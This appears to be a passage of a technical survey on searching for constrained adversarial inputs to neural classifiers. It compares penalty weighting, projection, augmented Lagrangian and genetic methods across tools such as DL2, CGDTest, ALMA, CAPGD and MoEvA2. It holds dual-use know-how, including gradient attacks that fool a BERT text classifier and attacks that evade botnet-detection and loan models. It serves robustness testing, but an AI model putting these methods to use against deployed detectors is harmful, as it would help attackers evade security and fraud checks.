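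Enforcing constraints directly can remove many terms from the loss. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the pixel range alone requires 6,144 comparisons. Fischer and colleagues calculate that extracting these from one example query leaves a loss of 11 terms. That count treats the query's ℓ∞ bound as a single term, but the system later splits the bound by feature, which puts 3,072 comparisons back into the loss.

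They ran ten instances of each query template on each set of images, with a limit of 120 seconds per instance. The table gives the number of successes and the mean time of the successful runs for three of the templates:

| Query | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen label, pixel range | 10 (0.2 s) | 10 (0.3 s) | 10 (8.3 s) |
| Chosen label, pixel range, ℓ∞ ball | 10 (6.4 s) | 10 (6.6 s) | 1 (12.0 s) |
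| Chosen label, some pixels fixed | 10 (1.4 s) | 10 (0.3 s) | 10 (11.8 s) |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and ImageNet contains larger ones, with 150,528 values per image in these tests. Adding the ball reduced the successes on ImageNet from ten to one. On CIFAR-10, every query still succeeded, but the search took about 20 to 35 times as long. Another pair of templates, which also set conditions on confidence, had the same drop in successes on ImageNet.

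These figures are consistent with the view that a large constraint is better kept outside the loss, but they don't prove it. A ball excludes many solutions however the program enforces it, and Fischer and colleagues note that the unsolved queries may have no solution. The paper doesn't compare these results with the same queries run with the ball passed to the optimiser as limits. The evidence from the fixed pixels is also ambiguous, because the paper doesn't explain whether the system treats an equality as a box with equal lower and upper limits or leaves it in the loss.

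That comparison would have been easy to run, since an ℓ∞ ball is itself a box. Combining it with the pixel range means taking the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. L-BFGS-B could have enforced the combined limits without any extra term in the loss.

Fischer and colleagues don't explain why they left the ball constraint in the loss. The most likely reason is that the query system identifies box constraints by the keyword "in", whereas users write the ball as a norm of the whole image. A similar tool would do better to convert such norms into limits before building the loss.

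### Text and other discrete inputs

Gradient search is hardest to apply to text because text models read discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and there are no small steps between one token and another. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes optimisation over discrete tokens as a central difficulty of attacks on text.

CGDTest avoids the problem by running gradient descent on a tweet's numerical encoding, with a penalty on changes outside the positions of the names, and then decoding the result. Nagisetty and colleagues acknowledge that decoding an encoded tweet doesn't always return the same tweet, and they discard results whose text outside the names no longer resembles the original.

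Masking would keep the encoded numbers exactly the same and make the penalty unnecessary. The tester would still need to discard results, because a decoder that uses context can change a word when only its neighbours' numbers have changed. The tester should also re-encode the decoded tweet and check its label, since the new encoding may differ from the one the search found.

CGDTest succeeded on 73 of 100 tweets. The best competing tool succeeded on 74, using particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best ones found so far. The other four tools succeeded on 56 to 67 per cent. A difference of one tweet is too small to rank the top two by success rate. CGDTest had a slightly better score for time. The tasks also differed, since CGDTest was meant to change only names and the other tools had their own rules about which edits to allow.

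In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) apply a change of variables to the tokens themselves, without a decoder. Each position in the text gets a list of unrestricted numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the list into probabilities. The network normally looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The attack instead adds random noise to the probabilities and feeds the network an average of the embeddings, weighted by the noisy probabilities. This calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities.

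The loss combines a hinge on the margin with penalties for text to which a language model assigns low probability and for changes in meaning. After the search, the program draws real texts from the probabilities until the network misclassifies one or the program reaches its limit. This check is essential because an average of two words isn't a word. If two words have embeddings 0 and 1 and the network errs only between 0.4 and 0.6, it misclassifies their average but neither word.

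In tests on BERT, a widely used language model, the attack reduced accuracy at sorting news articles from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues report that an earlier attack, which replaces words without using gradients, reduced it to 10.6 per cent. These figures measure only how often the network errs. The attack penalises disfluency and changes in meaning but does not rule them out, so a text that fools the network can still read badly or mean something different from the original.

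Region equality is easy to enforce in this setup because a fixed position can keep its original token with probability 1. A tester could therefore enforce CGDTest's rule about names on the words themselves.

Another approach keeps real text throughout and uses gradients only to suggest replacements. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) lists HotFlip and Greedy Coordinate Gradient among such attacks. These searches can enforce a constraint by removing forbidden replacements from the candidates. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes two filters that do this. One allows only tokens with similar embeddings, and the other rejects edits that introduce a new English word. The second suits attacks on single characters, where changing one letter can turn a word into another and so change what the text describes.

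### Where direct enforcement breaks down

Projection works best on convex sets. Suppose a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the search starts at 36. Any step that ends below 48 projects back to 36, so the search never reaches 60 unless a single step covers more than 12 months. Running one search for each permitted term is safer.

A minimum distance from x0 causes a different problem. If an input must differ from x0 by at least 0.05 under the ℓ∞ norm, six points are equally close to x0 in the running example, because any of the three features can move up or down by 0.05. Projecting x0 means choosing one of them with no information about which direction helps the search. Starting from a random point outside the forbidden region avoids this initial choice, but later steps can still enter the region.

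For many other distances, such as measures of visual similarity that use a neural network, there is no known formula for the nearest allowed point. Penalties can still be used, but Liang and colleagues warn that they don't guarantee an input that satisfies the constraint. They instead use PyGRANSO, a general solver that keeps the objective and the constraints separate and requires only functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. To speed it up, they combine the many limits on single pixels into fewer constraints. The solver reports how far its result violates the constraints. In their runs it accepted violations of up to 0.01, so its output still needs to be checked against the exact constraints.

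Repairs can undo each other when features depend on one another in a circle. Suppose the rules are a = b + c and c = a − 3, and a row has b = 4 and c = 2. The first repair sets a to 6, the second sets c to 3, the first then sets a to 7, and the values rise forever. Both rules can hold only when b = 3, and neither repair changes b. Simonetto and colleagues restrict repair to simple definitions to avoid such circles, but a program should still check that no definition depends on itself through the others.

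*CaFA* (2025) handles such relations together. It first runs an attack that respects the simpler limits on each feature, then passes the result to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. The formula contains the relations between features and a bound on how far the solver may move the row. The method lets the solver change some features, starting with those that appear least constrained, and uses binary search to keep their number small. Any row the solver returns is guaranteed to satisfy the relations. But the formula does not include the classifier, so the solver can undo the attack's change of label, and the program has to classify the row again.

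## Running the gradient search and balancing the terms

Even after a tester has enforced the simple input conditions directly, the loss often has separate terms for the label condition, relations between features, and perhaps visual similarity. A gradient method must reduce them all together. How much the penalty weights matter depends on whether the tester will accept any violation or wants the best one, such as the one closest to x0 or the one with the largest error.

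### When any violation will do

If any violating input will do, the weights don't affect which inputs count as solutions. Every term is non-negative, so a sum with positive weights is zero exactly when each term is zero. However, the path of the search depends on the weights, and a bad choice can prevent the search from finding a solution.

The running example shows this if x3 = 0.5 stays in the loss with a weight w:

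```
w · |x3 − 0.5|  +  max(zA − zB, 0)
```

Suppose plain gradient descent starts at x0 with a learning rate of 0.02, clips each feature to the ball after every step, and uses a slope of zero where x3 is exactly 0.5. The label term pushes x3 up until the label changes to B, and the first term then brings it back:

| Weight w | Steps until the loss is zero | Path of x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | rises to 0.578, then creeps back |
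| 1 | 5 | rises to 0.56, then returns |
| 2 | 3 | rises to 0.54, then returns |
| 10 | never | jumps between 0.4 and 0.6 |

The three successful runs end at the same violation, (0.42, 0.58, 0.5), and they reach it exactly only because the numbers involved are round. With a weight of 1.1, each step moves x3 by 0.022, so x3 alternates between 0.514 and 0.492 forever. A program therefore needs to shrink its steps, or to allow a tolerance on the equality and then correct the result so that the equality holds exactly.

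DL2's queries are searches of this kind. Fischer and colleagues minimise the loss with L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and tests the length of each step before accepting it. Each step takes more computation than in plain gradient descent, but this is practical because a query's loss doesn't depend on a whole batch of training data. If the optimiser has found no solution after a certain time, DL2 restarts it from new values drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a form of random sampling in which each point depends on the one before. Restarts help because any gradient method can stop at a local minimum, where the loss is positive but every small step raises it.

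### How many terms a search can carry

Fischer and colleagues ran three tests of how DL2 scales. In the first, DL2 searched for a list of numbers whose sum lies between 1,000 and 1,001. Every run succeeded. The running time stayed constant for lists of up to 8,192 numbers and then grew in proportion to the list's length, so a large input is not an obstacle by itself.

In the second test, the search must find a number i that is either below −c or above c, and again every run succeeded. DL2 multiplies the two losses, which gives c² − i² between the limits. This falls as i moves away from zero in either direction, so only a search that started at exactly zero would get stuck. Fischer and colleagues present the test as a conflict between two objectives that gets worse as c grows, but the conflict is milder than that sounds. The test therefore reveals little about terms joined by "and", where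 progress on one can undo progress on another.

The third test has that difficulty. It asks for a change to an image of a handwritten 9 that gives the image a chosen other label. The change must also increase from left to right along the first k rows and from top to bottom along the first k columns. Each ordered row or column adds 27 comparisons. Fischer and colleagues tried all nine possible labels, with a limit of 300 seconds each:

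| Ordered rows and columns (k of each) | Comparisons | Solved, of 9 | Mean time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.02 s |
| 5 | 270 | 9 | 11 s |
| 10 | 540 | 9 | 89 s |
| 20 | 1,080 | 6 | 213 s |
| 28 | 1,512 | 1 | 271 s |

With all 28 rows and no columns, or all columns and no rows, DL2 had to satisfy 756 comparisons and still solved all nine queries. (The mean time for columns alone is 270.83 seconds, the same figure printed for the one success with rows and columns together, so one is probably a copying error.) Some of the eight unsolved queries may have no solution, but the steep rise in time begins well before any query fails.

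A change of variables would remove these comparisons from the loss. For an ordered row, the search can adjust the first value and 27 positive increments, so the row always increases. For rows and columns together, each pixel's change can be a common starting value plus the sum of positive amounts over the rectangle from the image's top-left corner to that pixel. This excludes some permitted changes, but every image the search tries satisfies all 1,512 comparisons.

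### When the search also optimises something

A tester may want to find the worst violation, or the smallest change that causes one. This adds a term to the loss that has no natural zero, and the search can lower the total loss by breaking a constraint to improve that term. Whether the result satisfies the constraints then depends on the weights.

In the running example, let the goal be the largest possible lead of B over A, with x3 = 0.5 as a constraint in the loss. Write d for x3 − 0.5. Raising x3 by one unit adds 2 units to B's lead, so the part of the loss that involves x3 is −2d plus a penalty. An absolute-value penalty gives

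```
−2·d + w·|d|
```

If w is below 2, the gain exceeds the penalty and x3 moves to the edge of the ball. If w is above 2, the minimum is at d = 0, so the constraint holds exactly. This kind of penalty is called exact because a finite weight is enough to enforce the constraint.

With a quadratic penalty, the loss −2d + λd² is lowest at d = 1/λ, which is 0.01 for λ = 100 and 0.001 for λ = 1,000. No finite λ brings the error to zero, because at d = 0 the penalty has zero slope, while increasing d still lowers the loss by 2 per unit. A large λ also slows the rest of the search, because plain gradient descent on x3 is stable only if the learning rate is below 1/λ. At λ = 1,000, x1 then moves by less than 0.002 per step and needs more than 50 steps to get from 0.5 to 0.4.

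An augmented Lagrangian method keeps the smooth quadratic term and adds a linear one, whose weight μ is called a multiplier:

```
minimise     −2·d + μ·d + (ρ/2)·d²
then set     μ  to  μ + ρ·d
```

With ρ = 10 and μ = 0, the first minimum is at d = 0.2. The update sets μ to 0 + 10 · 0.2 = 2. The linear terms now cancel, so the next minimum is at d = 0. This calculation ignores the ball. If the program also clips x3 to at most 0.6, d is 0.1 in the first two rounds, μ rises to 1 and then to 2, and the third round gives d = 0.

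The number 2 appears in both methods because it is the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint is violated more. An absolute-value penalty needs a weight above this rate, and the multiplier converges to the rate itself. In a real network, the rate changes from point to point and isn't known in advance. Rony and colleagues cite evidence that the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models.

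### CGDTest's two gradients

CGDTest's loss belongs to the second kind, even though the method seems to look for any violation. Each step follows the constraint gradient plus the gradient of a classification loss for the target label. The search starts from a batch of random inputs that satisfy the input conditions and stops when one of them has the target label and a constraint loss of zero.

If the time limit passes first, the program reports "incomplete". Nagisetty and colleagues also mention an optional tolerance, which lets the search stop when the constraint loss is small but not zero.

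If the classification loss is cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, the sum can't reach zero either. In the running example with target B, cross-entropy pushes x3 upwards with a slope of 1.32 at x0 and at least 1.07 everywhere in the ball. The loss for the equality x3 = 0.5 pulls it back with a slope of 1. With equal weights, x3 therefore drifts away from 0.5 throughout the ball, even after the label has changed to B. A weight of 1.6 on the constraint gradient would reverse this. Nagisetty and colleagues note that weighting the two gradients separately may give better results, but they don't report which weights they used.

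An input can be a solution without being a global minimum of both losses. For example, (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) is a solution, but it doesn't minimize cross-entropy towards B, which keeps falling as B's lead grows. They overlook this in their own account of the search, where they picture two loss landscapes and claim that a solution exists only if one input is a global minimum of both.

CGDTest also adds noise to escape local minima. Nagisetty and colleagues compare this noise to gradient surgery (Yu et al., 2020), which removes the part of one gradient that conflicts with another. The difference matters to anyone who rebuilds the tool, because random noise would leave the conflict in place. For example, when x3 is above 0.5, the hinge on the margin has the gradient (2, −2, −2) and the equality has (0, 0, 1). Gradient surgery on the first gradient leaves (2, −2, 0), which is the same as masking x3.

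### CGDTest on image classifiers

Nagisetty and colleagues compared CGDTest with other tools on image classifiers of 6,000 to 138 million parameters, with a limit of 600 seconds per task. The score is the total time in seconds, and each failure counts as 1,200 seconds, twice the limit. Lower is better. The gradient tools scored as follows:

| Tool | Norm ball | Disguised | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
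| AutoAttack | 17,459 | not run | not run |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack | 18,260 | not run | not run |
| CGDTest | 18,476 | 143,011 | 45,171 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 19,713 | not run | not run |
| Basic Iterative Method | 23,121 | not run | not run |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 43,221 | not run | not run |

The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and the Basic Iterative Method repeats this with smaller steps. Brendel and Bethge's attack moves along the border between classes while reducing the distance to the original image.

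On norm balls, CGDTest trails AutoAttack by 1,017 seconds, which is less than the penalty for one failure. One task with a different outcome could reverse the order of the top three. The conflicting radii, 0.2 and 0.02, also matter because a ball ten times wider makes the task much easier and could change the gaps between the tools.

The other two columns include none of the five gradient-based rivals, because their interfaces don't accept these constraints. A random fuzzer that failed every task on these constraints scored 780,000 seconds, which implies 650 tasks. CGDTest's scores therefore mean it failed at most 119 tasks on disguised examples and at most 37 on flow, so it solved at least 82 and 94 per cent respectively. These are good results for a general tool, but without the rivals the table is evidence of what a user can express in CGDTest and hardly any evidence that it searches better.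 A programmer could extend an ordinary PGD attack with a few more hinge terms to require that the original label come second.

Nagisetty and colleagues leave DL2 out of their comparison and describe it as a way to train networks, although it also searches for inputs. DL2 would have been the most informative baseline because its queries use the same constraint language.

Their headline percentages also need careful reading. They report a gain of 309.13 per cent over the next best tool on disguised examples, but the table implies a gain of about 324 per cent over that tool, the verifier Crown-IBP, which scored 606,400. The reported gain of over 1,500 per cent on flow matches the table, but the next best tool there was a genetic algorithm that solved few tasks.

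### Unweighted penalties for tabular data

For loan applications and network traffic, Simonetto and colleagues built C-PGD, which maximises the classification error minus the sum of all penalties:

```
error(x)  −  penalty 1(x)  −  penalty 2(x)  −  ...
```

The sum includes only the convex penalties, and repair handles the other constraints. The penalties have no weights, so the units of each quantity affect how much its penalty counts. For example, measuring a loan's instalment in cents instead of dollars makes the penalty for the same error a hundred times larger.

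C-PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. For each feature, some terms of the loss may push the value up and others down, and the whole step goes in the direction with the larger total slope, however small the difference. In the running example, the constraint x3 = 0.5 can stand in for a relation between features. C-PGD maximises the cross-entropy for the original label A, whose slope in x3 is 0.68 at x0 and stays below 1 in the ball. The penalty has a slope of 1, so the search moves x3 towards 0.5. If all logits were ten times larger, every label would stay the same, but the slope of the cross-entropy near the border between A and B would be about 10, and the search would push x3 away from 0.5.

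*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attributes C-PGD's weak results to four other features of the search: its fixed step-size schedule, its failure to adapt to progress, the lack of a constraint check between steps, and its single starting point.

The original implementation's step-size schedule divides a run into seven stages. Steps in the first stage are a tenth of the ball's radius, and steps in each later stage are ten times smaller than in the one before. The first stage therefore accounts for about 90 per cent of the distance the search can cover. In the running example, a run of 35 steps would have five steps of 0.01, then five of 0.001 and so on. Each feature could move by about 0.056 in total, which changes x2 − x1 by at most 0.11. A violation needs a change of 0.15, so this run would fail however good its gradients were.

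The replacement, CAPGD, starts with a step size of twice the radius. At checkpoints, it halves the step size if either the loss improved in fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint, or the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint. For momentum, it combines three quarters of the gradient step with a quarter of the previous move. The attack runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point in the ball.

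Implementing these rules from the formulas requires some caution. The formula for the first halving rule is correct, but the text reverses it, so that success would shrink the step. The momentum formula has the new point on both sides of the equation, whereas the usual version uses the difference between the current point and the previous one.

CAPGD finds far more valid adversarial rows than C-PGD on three of four datasets, but it still uses the unweighted sum and measures progress by it. A step that raises the error by 0.2 and breaks a relation by 0.1 therefore counts as an improvement. The algorithm returns the point with the highest sum, which may be invalid. If B's lead over A served as the error in the running example, the invalid point (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) would score 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, while the valid point (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) would score 0.1. This is another reason to save every valid violation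 found during the search.

### Searching for the weight

Carlini and Wagner, whose loss is a distance plus c times a label term, find c by repeating the whole search with different values.

In the running example with x3 fixed, squared ℓ2 distance and a hinge on the margin towards B, the loss is

```
(x1 − 0.5)² + (x2 − 0.5)² + c · max(zA − zB, 0)
```

For c = 0.05, the minimum is at (0.45, 0.55, 0.5), where A still leads by 0.1. At c = 0.075, the minimum reaches (0.425, 0.575, 0.5), on the border between the two labels. It stays there for larger c because the hinge is an exact penalty.

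A larger c disturbs the descent. With a learning rate of 0.05 and c = 0.1, x1 and x2 move by at most 0.01 per step and stay close to the border. With c = 1, they jump by almost 0.1 whenever the label is A, then drift back until the label is A again. Carlini and Wagner observed the same pattern on MNIST when they tried values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and it always succeeded but made larger changes when c was above 1.

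They therefore choose the smallest c that works. They find it with a modified binary search, raising c after a failed run and lowering it after a successful one. The resulting change is within 5 per cent of the best over all values of c in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent of cases. The search takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of objectives, they used 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target label. Most of these steps were a precaution, since Adam usually came within 5 per cent of its final result in the first 1,000 steps of a run.

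They also start the search from several random points near the original image to avoid local minima. They draw these points from a ball whose radius is the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far, so the starting region shrinks as the search finds closer examples.

Carlini and Wagner's claim that some c always makes the weighted problem equivalent to the original one depends on the label term. If the hinge in the example is squared, A's lead at the minimum is 0.3/(1 + 8c), which is positive for every c, so the label never changes. The squared hinge works when the search accepts any violation, but once the loss also includes a distance, the hinge must require A to trail by some margin. With a margin of 0.05, the label changes once c exceeds 0.75.

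### Adjusting the weight during the search

The threshold of 0.075 is the multiplier of the label condition in this problem. An augmented Lagrangian method estimates such a multiplier during the search, instead of finding it through repeated runs. Rony and colleagues used this idea in an attack called ALMA. They found the textbook method too slow for attacks, which usually run for only a few hundred steps, because it minimises the loss almost fully before each update of the multiplier. ALMA therefore updates the multiplier at every step.

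The label condition enters as the ratio of logit differences, written y below and negative once the label has changed. ALMA adds this function of y to the distance:

```
y ≥ 0:    μ·y + μ·ρ·y² + ρ²·y³/6        slope  μ + 2·μ·ρ·y + ρ²·y²/2
y < 0:    μ·y / (1 − ρ·y)               slope  μ / (1 − ρ·y)²
```

The slope at the current y becomes the proposed new multiplier. At x0, y is 0.375 and the slope is 1.82, with μ and ρ both starting at 1, so the weight of the label condition rises. At the violation (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), y is about −0.14 and the slope is 0.77 times μ, so the weight falls and the distance term gains influence.

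Setting μ directly to each proposed value makes the search unstable. ALMA instead moves μ a tenth of the way to the proposed value in runs of 1,000 steps, and half of the way in runs of 100. If μ is 1 and the proposed value is 1.82, a 1,000-step run sets μ to 1.08. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the ℓ2 size of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71.

The second number, ρ, controls how sharply the penalty rises. Every ten steps, ALMA multiplies it by 1.2 if the search has found no adversarial example yet and y hasn't fallen by at least 5 per cent. Raising ρ helps the search reach a first success but makes the final change larger. The length of the first step is set to move the image a preset distance from the original. The learning rate stays constant until the first success, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value while the search reduces the distance. ALMA returns the closest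 adversarial example it found.

Because the method doesn't depend on the geometry of a norm, it also works with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look, and with LPIPS, which compares images by the activations of a neural network. The table sets ALMA with 1,000 steps beside Carlini and Wagner's method with nine values of c and up to 1,000 steps for each. It gives the median distance, where smaller is better, and the number of forward passes through the network:

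| Distance | Images | Search over c | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 (7,976 passes) | 0.38 (1,000 passes) |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 0.57 (7,248) | 0.35 (1,000) |
| CIEDE2000 | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 (6,729) | 0.78 (1,000) |
| CIEDE2000 | ImageNet | 1.39 (5,635) | 0.63 (1,000) |
| LPIPS, in hundredths | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 (6,658) | 0.60 (1,000) |
| LPIPS, in hundredths | ImageNet | 2.07 (4,950) | 1.13 (1,000) |

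Each figure is a geometric mean over three networks. Both methods succeeded on almost every image, so the medians are comparable. ALMA found smaller changes in five of the six cases, with a fifth to an eighth of the work. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because ALMA also uses a different label term, optimiser and step schedule.

On MNIST, Rony and colleagues report a success rate of 40 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 100 per cent for ALMA. This exaggerates the difference, because the 40 per cent is a geometric mean over four networks, one of which the attack fooled on only 3 per cent of images. Even with complete success on the other three, the mean would be about 42 per cent. The attack did fail on that one network, and running it for ten times as many steps did not help.

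Attacks built for one norm can still do better. On ImageNet, the FMN attack had a median ℓ1 change of 7.58, compared with 12.10 for ALMA, although FMN succeeded on 94 per cent of images and ALMA on all of them. A specialised attack is worth trying first when the tester's distance has a fast projection, while multipliers are most useful for distances and relations without one.

### Multipliers for a pair of networks

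A search for inputs on which two networks disagree can use an ordinary violation formula if it fixes the label each network must output. Searching for the largest disagreement instead requires an objective, and any condition on one of the networks then competes with that objective.

Suppose a compressed version of the example network computes B's logit as 2.4·x2 + 2·x3 − 1 and is otherwise identical. The tester wants the compressed network to prefer B over A by as much as possible while the original network keeps label A by a margin of at least 0.02. With x3 fixed at 0.5, the problem is:

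```
maximise      2.4·x2 − 2·x1 − 0.3
subject to    2·x2 − 2·x1 − 0.28 ≤ 0
```

PGD can handle the ball constraint by projection and the condition on the original network with a multiplier. With ρ = 10 and a multiplier of zero, the first round ends at (0.41, 0.6, 0.5), where the condition fails by 0.1 and both networks choose B. The update then raises the multiplier to 10 · 0.1 = 1. The second round ends at (0.46, 0.6, 0.5), where the original network scores A at 1.22 and B at 1.20, while the compressed network scores B at 1.44. The networks now disagree, and the condition holds exactly.

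For an inequality such as this one, the multiplier must not be negative, because a negative multiplier would lower the loss when an input breaks the condition. The program resets any negative value to zero after each update.

However well a gradient search balances its terms, the largest disagreement it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) train several networks for the same task and discard those that disagree most with the others, because they expect correct networks to behave alike and faulty ones to fail in different ways. A gradient search that missed a large disagreement would make a faulty network look reliable, so they use a verifier to check whether any input makes two networks differ by at least a given amount, and narrow that amount down by binary search.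 They report that this selects networks better than gradient-based optimisation does.

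## Genetic search with the same loss

A genetic algorithm can search for a violation without computing a gradient. It keeps a population of candidate inputs and repeatedly produces new ones from those with better fitness scores. Nagisetty and colleagues point out that the constraint loss can serve as the fitness score, with lower values counting as better.

Each round, or generation, has the same steps. Selection picks parents, usually favouring those with better fitness. Crossover builds a child by taking some features from one parent and the rest from another. Mutation changes a few of the child's features at random. The algorithm then scores the children and keeps the best of the old and new candidates for the next generation.

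One generation of the running example shows how this works. Suppose x3 stays at 0.5 and the population holds four candidates, all with label A:

| Candidate | Hinge on the margin | Indicator with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.43, 0.52, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| (0.51, 0.59, 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| (0.48, 0.50, 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| (0.55, 0.48, 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.5 |

With the hinge as fitness, selection picks the first two. A child that inherits the low x1 of the first and the high x2 of the second is (0.43, 0.59, 0.5). Its logits for A and B are 1.16 and 1.18, so it violates the property.

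The algorithm compares candidates by fitness, preferring lower values, and doesn't use gradients. The fitness can therefore have jumps and kinks, and features can be whole numbers or categories. If selection depends only on the order of the scores, the scale of the logits doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the order of the margins unchanged. A sigmoid of the margin also preserves this order at any temperature, until rounding makes different values equal. Scale does matter when the fitness adds a label term to a distance or a penalty.

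### An indicator still gives no direction

In the table above, the indicator gives every candidate the same score, so selection chooses parents at random and picks the two useful ones only one time in six. The search is essentially random until some candidate changes label by chance.

Unlike gradient descent on an indicator, random search keeps trying new inputs, and in a small problem that can be enough to find a violation. In the running example with x3 fixed, where one uniform draw in 32 succeeds, 100 draws find a violation about 96 per cent of the time. Finding one becomes much harder with more features. Suppose every feature counts equally and, as in the example, the label changes only when the features' combined shift exceeds three quarters of the most the ball allows. A random draw then succeeds with probability 1/32 for two features, about 1 in 390,000 for ten, and about 1 in 27 billion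 for twenty. A fitness based on the margin avoids this problem because it improves as an input gets closer to a violation.

If x3 can vary, random draws almost never satisfy the region's equality constraint, x3 = 0.5. A mask that prevents x3 from mutating solves this, because crossover between parents with x3 = 0.5 also leaves it at 0.5. Repair also works: the program resets x3 to 0.5 before scoring each child.

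Allowing a tolerance on x3 is less reliable because it admits false hits. If the tester accepts any x3 between 0.49 and 0.51, about one in 316 uniform draws from the whole ball meets the tolerance and has label B. Some of these, such as (0.43, 0.575, 0.51), change to label A when x3 is reset to 0.5.

### How MoEvA2 works

Simonetto and colleagues built a genetic attack called MoEvA2 for tables with many relations between features. It needs only the model's predicted probabilities. For a classifier with two classes, such as rejected and accepted loans, it starts from a row in class 1 and minimises three numbers:

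```
g1(x) = predicted probability of class 1        must be below the decision threshold
g2(x) = distance from the original row          must be at most ε
g3(x) = sum of the penalties for all relations  must be 0
```

The penalties are the same ones that C-PGD subtracts from its objective. A candidate is a valid violation when it meets all three conditions.

The population starts as identical copies of the original row. Simonetto and colleagues found this more effective than starting from random rows, which they attribute to the original already satisfying every relation. Crossover can't produce anything new from identical copies, so the first changes come from mutation.

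MoEvA2 uses two-point crossover, which usually cuts the list of features at two places and takes the part between the cuts from one parent and the rest from the other. Simonetto and colleagues argue that this helps preserve the constraints because children keep their parents' values. That holds for limits on single features but not for relations between features. Suppose one parent borrows 10,000 with an instalment of 332 and the other borrows 9,000 with an instalment of 299, at the same rate and term. A child with an amount of 10,000 and an instalment of 299 breaks the loan equation. Two-point crossover separates neighbouring features less often than distant ones, so it helps to put related columns next to each other.

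Mutation changes only the features an attacker can control and keeps each within its limits. MoEvA2 uses polynomial mutation, which makes small changes more often than large ones.

The main text and appendix differ on how MoEvA2 chooses parents. In the main text, it draws two candidates and prefers the one that is better under the Pareto ranking described below, but in the appendix it chooses parents purely at random. If the choice is random, the search favours better candidates only when selecting which ones survive.

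### Pareto ranking

MoEvA2 makes that decision with R-NSGA-III, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first Pareto front. Removing them and repeating the test gives the second front, and so on. The algorithm keeps whole fronts in order until the next one is too large for the remaining places, then fills those places with candidates from that front that represent different trade-offs between the objectives.

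In the running example, the condition x3 = 0.5 can stand in for a relation, and the margin of A over B can replace the predicted probability:

| Candidate | Margin | ℓ2 distance | Penalty | Margin + penalty | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |
| (0.42, 0.58, 0.5) | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.02 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) | −0.3 | 0.17 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 |
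| (0.55, 0.5, 0.55) | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2 |

Like CAPGD's objective, an unweighted sum of margin and penalty ranks the invalid point (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) above the valid violation (0.42, 0.58, 0.5). Pareto ranking gives both points the same rank, so a large gain in margin can't displace a candidate that satisfies the relation. The tester also doesn't have to choose weights for the three objectives.

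Changing the weights in a sum of losses doesn't always bring the most useful candidate to the top. Suppose three candidates have (label loss, penalty) values of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). No choice of positive weights ranks the third one first, even though it may be the best starting point for finding a candidate that satisfies both conditions. Pareto ranking keeps all three because none of them is better than another on both values.

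This protection also fills many of the population's places with candidates that are far from a violation. The original row is always in the first front because no other candidate has distance zero, and rows with tiny, useless changes often join it. Because g3 adds up the penalties, the units of each relation matter as much as they do in C-PGD.

MoEvA2 returns its final population. Only another valid violation can dominate a valid violation, but when the first front is larger than the population, the algorithm has to discard part of that front, which may include valid violations. The program should therefore save each valid violation as soon as it appears, as in a gradient search.

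With more than two classes, Simonetto and colleagues propose minimising the probability of the original label. This can rank an input that keeps the original label ahead of one that changes it. In the running example, (0.4, 0.545, 0.5) keeps label A with a probability of 0.394 for A, while (0.445, 0.6, 0.5) has label B even though its probability for A is higher, at 0.398. Ranking by the margin correctly puts the second input first.

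### Results on loans and network traffic

Simonetto and colleagues tested MoEvA2 on two small neural networks. One predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other detects traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. They attacked 4,000 loan applications and 389 botnet records, all from the class an attacker would want to escape. They scaled the features to between 0 and 1 and set the ℓ2 radius to 0.2 for loans and 4 for traffic. MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations on loans and 1,000 on traffic.

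In the table, "valid" is the share of inputs for which the attack found a candidate that satisfies the relations and lies within the radius. "Wrong label" ignores the relations, and "both" requires one candidate to meet all the conditions:

| Data | Attack | Valid | Wrong label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
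| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
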